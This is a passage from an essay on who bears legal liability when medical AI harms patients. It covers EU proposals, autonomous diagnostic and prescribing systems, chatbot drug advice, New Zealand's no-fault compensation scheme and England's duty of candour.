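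The directive doesn't cover claims that the doctor or the hospital was negligent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals.

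As a result, a patient with good evidence of a systematic fault may find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the people who treated him. That could take some pressure off the junior doctor. Without such a fault, she and her hospital are still the obvious defendants. Giorgetti and colleagues mention that several parties can be jointly and severally liable, so the patient may collect the full amount from any of them. This helps him but doesn't ensure that they divide the cost fairly.

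### Systems that act without a clinician

Liability is simpler when software makes a diagnosis without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It gives a result without a specialist reading the image, so a primary care clinic can use it to decide which patients to refer. Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and has accepted liability for the system's performance when clinics use it as directed.

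The American Medical Association took a similar position in its 2019 policy, which held that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnoses and must accept it. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a British paper from 2020, attributes a sliding scale of liability to the Canadian Association of Radiologists. On this scale, the clinician is liable while the software only assists her. As the software becomes more autonomous, liability moves towards the manufacturer, provided the clinician can prove that she used it exactly as intended.

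The sliding scale is sensible, but it depends on how autonomous a system is in practice, which the label may not show. The chest-pain system only assists clinicians, but in a department where everyone follows its score, the score determines who goes home nearly as much as an autonomous system would, and the manufacturer bears much less of the liability. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to keep a clinician in the process even when she adds little. Regulators could discourage this by looking at how often clinicians depart from a system's advice.

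A trial in Utah extends autonomous AI from screening to prescribing. In January 2026 the state's Department of Commerce announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The programme covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system handles that class on its own. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

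Renewing a prescription is a more limited task than diagnosing chest pain, because a clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug. The danger is that something has changed since then, such as the patient's kidney function or his other medicines. If the system missed the change, he could claim against a company and an insurer, but no doctor could be said to have approved the renewal. He would probably find it easier to get compensation than the man with chest pain, but it is less clear who would explain the decision to him.

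Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, look at chatbots that advise patients directly. In one study, investigators asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely combine the Covid drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, although any prescriber would recognise the danger. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the learned intermediary doctrine works differently here, since no clinician receives the company's warning and acts on it. They see a more urgent consequence in ordinary malpractice law, which may require clinicians to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their prescriptions. Doctors could then be liable for failing to correct advice from a system they never chose and didn't know their patient was using.

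### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues expect negligence law to work worse as medical AI improves. Doctors who follow a very accurate system will harm fewer patients, but it will also be harder to show that they were negligent to follow it, so the patients who are harmed will be less likely to receive compensation. A court could still award compensation by insisting that the doctor should have noticed the error, but they call that a legal fiction because clinicians can't reliably catch such errors. They also reject letting patients sue the system itself, partly because nobody can say what it would mean for a mathematical model to be negligent.

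Their alternative is no-fault compensation, under which the patient would only have to show that the outcome was unexpected and harmful. He would not need to find out whether the data or the model caused the low score, or whether another doctor would have followed it. New Zealand has had such a scheme for all personal injuries since 1974. Patients there cannot sue for damages. Instead, they apply to the Accident Compensation Corporation, whose staff gather the evidence and send a written decision that the patient can appeal. General taxation and levies on earnings pay for treatment injury claims.

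From 1992, patients in New Zealand had to show medical error to receive compensation. The government dropped this requirement in 2005, after which more patients received compensation and the cost rose. A no-fault scheme still needs some test of causation. In New Zealand the test is whether the injury was a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's underlying condition. In the chest-pain case, somebody would again have to separate the damage the delay caused from the damage the heart attack would have done anyway.

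The more serious objection is that the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer may never have to account for what they did if the fund pays the patient without establishing who was at fault. Critics also argue that no-fault schemes weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

Holm and colleagues answer part of this. Supporters of no-fault schemes claim that clinicians report errors more readily, and are more willing to explain and apologise, when they don't fear a lawsuit. A doctor whose lawyer has told her to say nothing gives the patient little account of what happened. The proposed fund could also take over patients' rights against developers and recover its payments when a design fault caused the harm. That would keep some pressure on developers and spare patients the investigation. But the fund might find it cheaper to pay small claims than to pursue a developer, and patients would not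 necessarily hear what it learned.

New Zealand separates no-fault compensation from accountability. A patient who wants an explanation can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates whether clinicians and hospitals respected patients' rights and can refer a clinician for prosecution before a disciplinary tribunal. No-fault compensation therefore prevents scrutiny only if a country abolishes the lawsuit and puts nothing in its place. For AI, the replacement would also need authority over the manufacturer, which health care complaints bodies often lack.

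### What the law can supply

The law can solve compensation more completely than any other part of the problem. Strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund can pay for the patient's care even if nobody was careless. None of them gives the software legal duties or requires a judge to decide whether it can follow a rule. They also don't establish that anybody deserves blame, since the harm may just have been bad luck.

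Unlike a hospital panel, a court can also order a software company to hand over documents and make its engineers testify. It could then find out how often the system missed heart attacks and who knew. The patient may still never learn this, or why his score was low, because most claims settle, and settlements often include a promise of confidentiality.

Legislators can require that patients be given an explanation without having to sue. In England, the statutory duty of candour already obliges hospitals to tell patients when care has caused them serious harm, give them a truthful account of what the hospital knows, and apologise. The duty doesn't depend on fault, but it falls on the hospital, not the company whose software was involved, so the hospital can pass on only what the company has told it. A legislature could extend the duty to manufacturers, or a hospital could write a similar duty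 into its contract with the manufacturer.

Lawyers and managers may also assume that legal liability is all there is to accountability. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, separates legal liability from clinical responsibility, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations, and finds that people often conflate the four. It cites a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses. A court could order someone to pay compensation for each missed diagnosis, but it could not make the developers of an opaque system explain errors whose cause they don't know.
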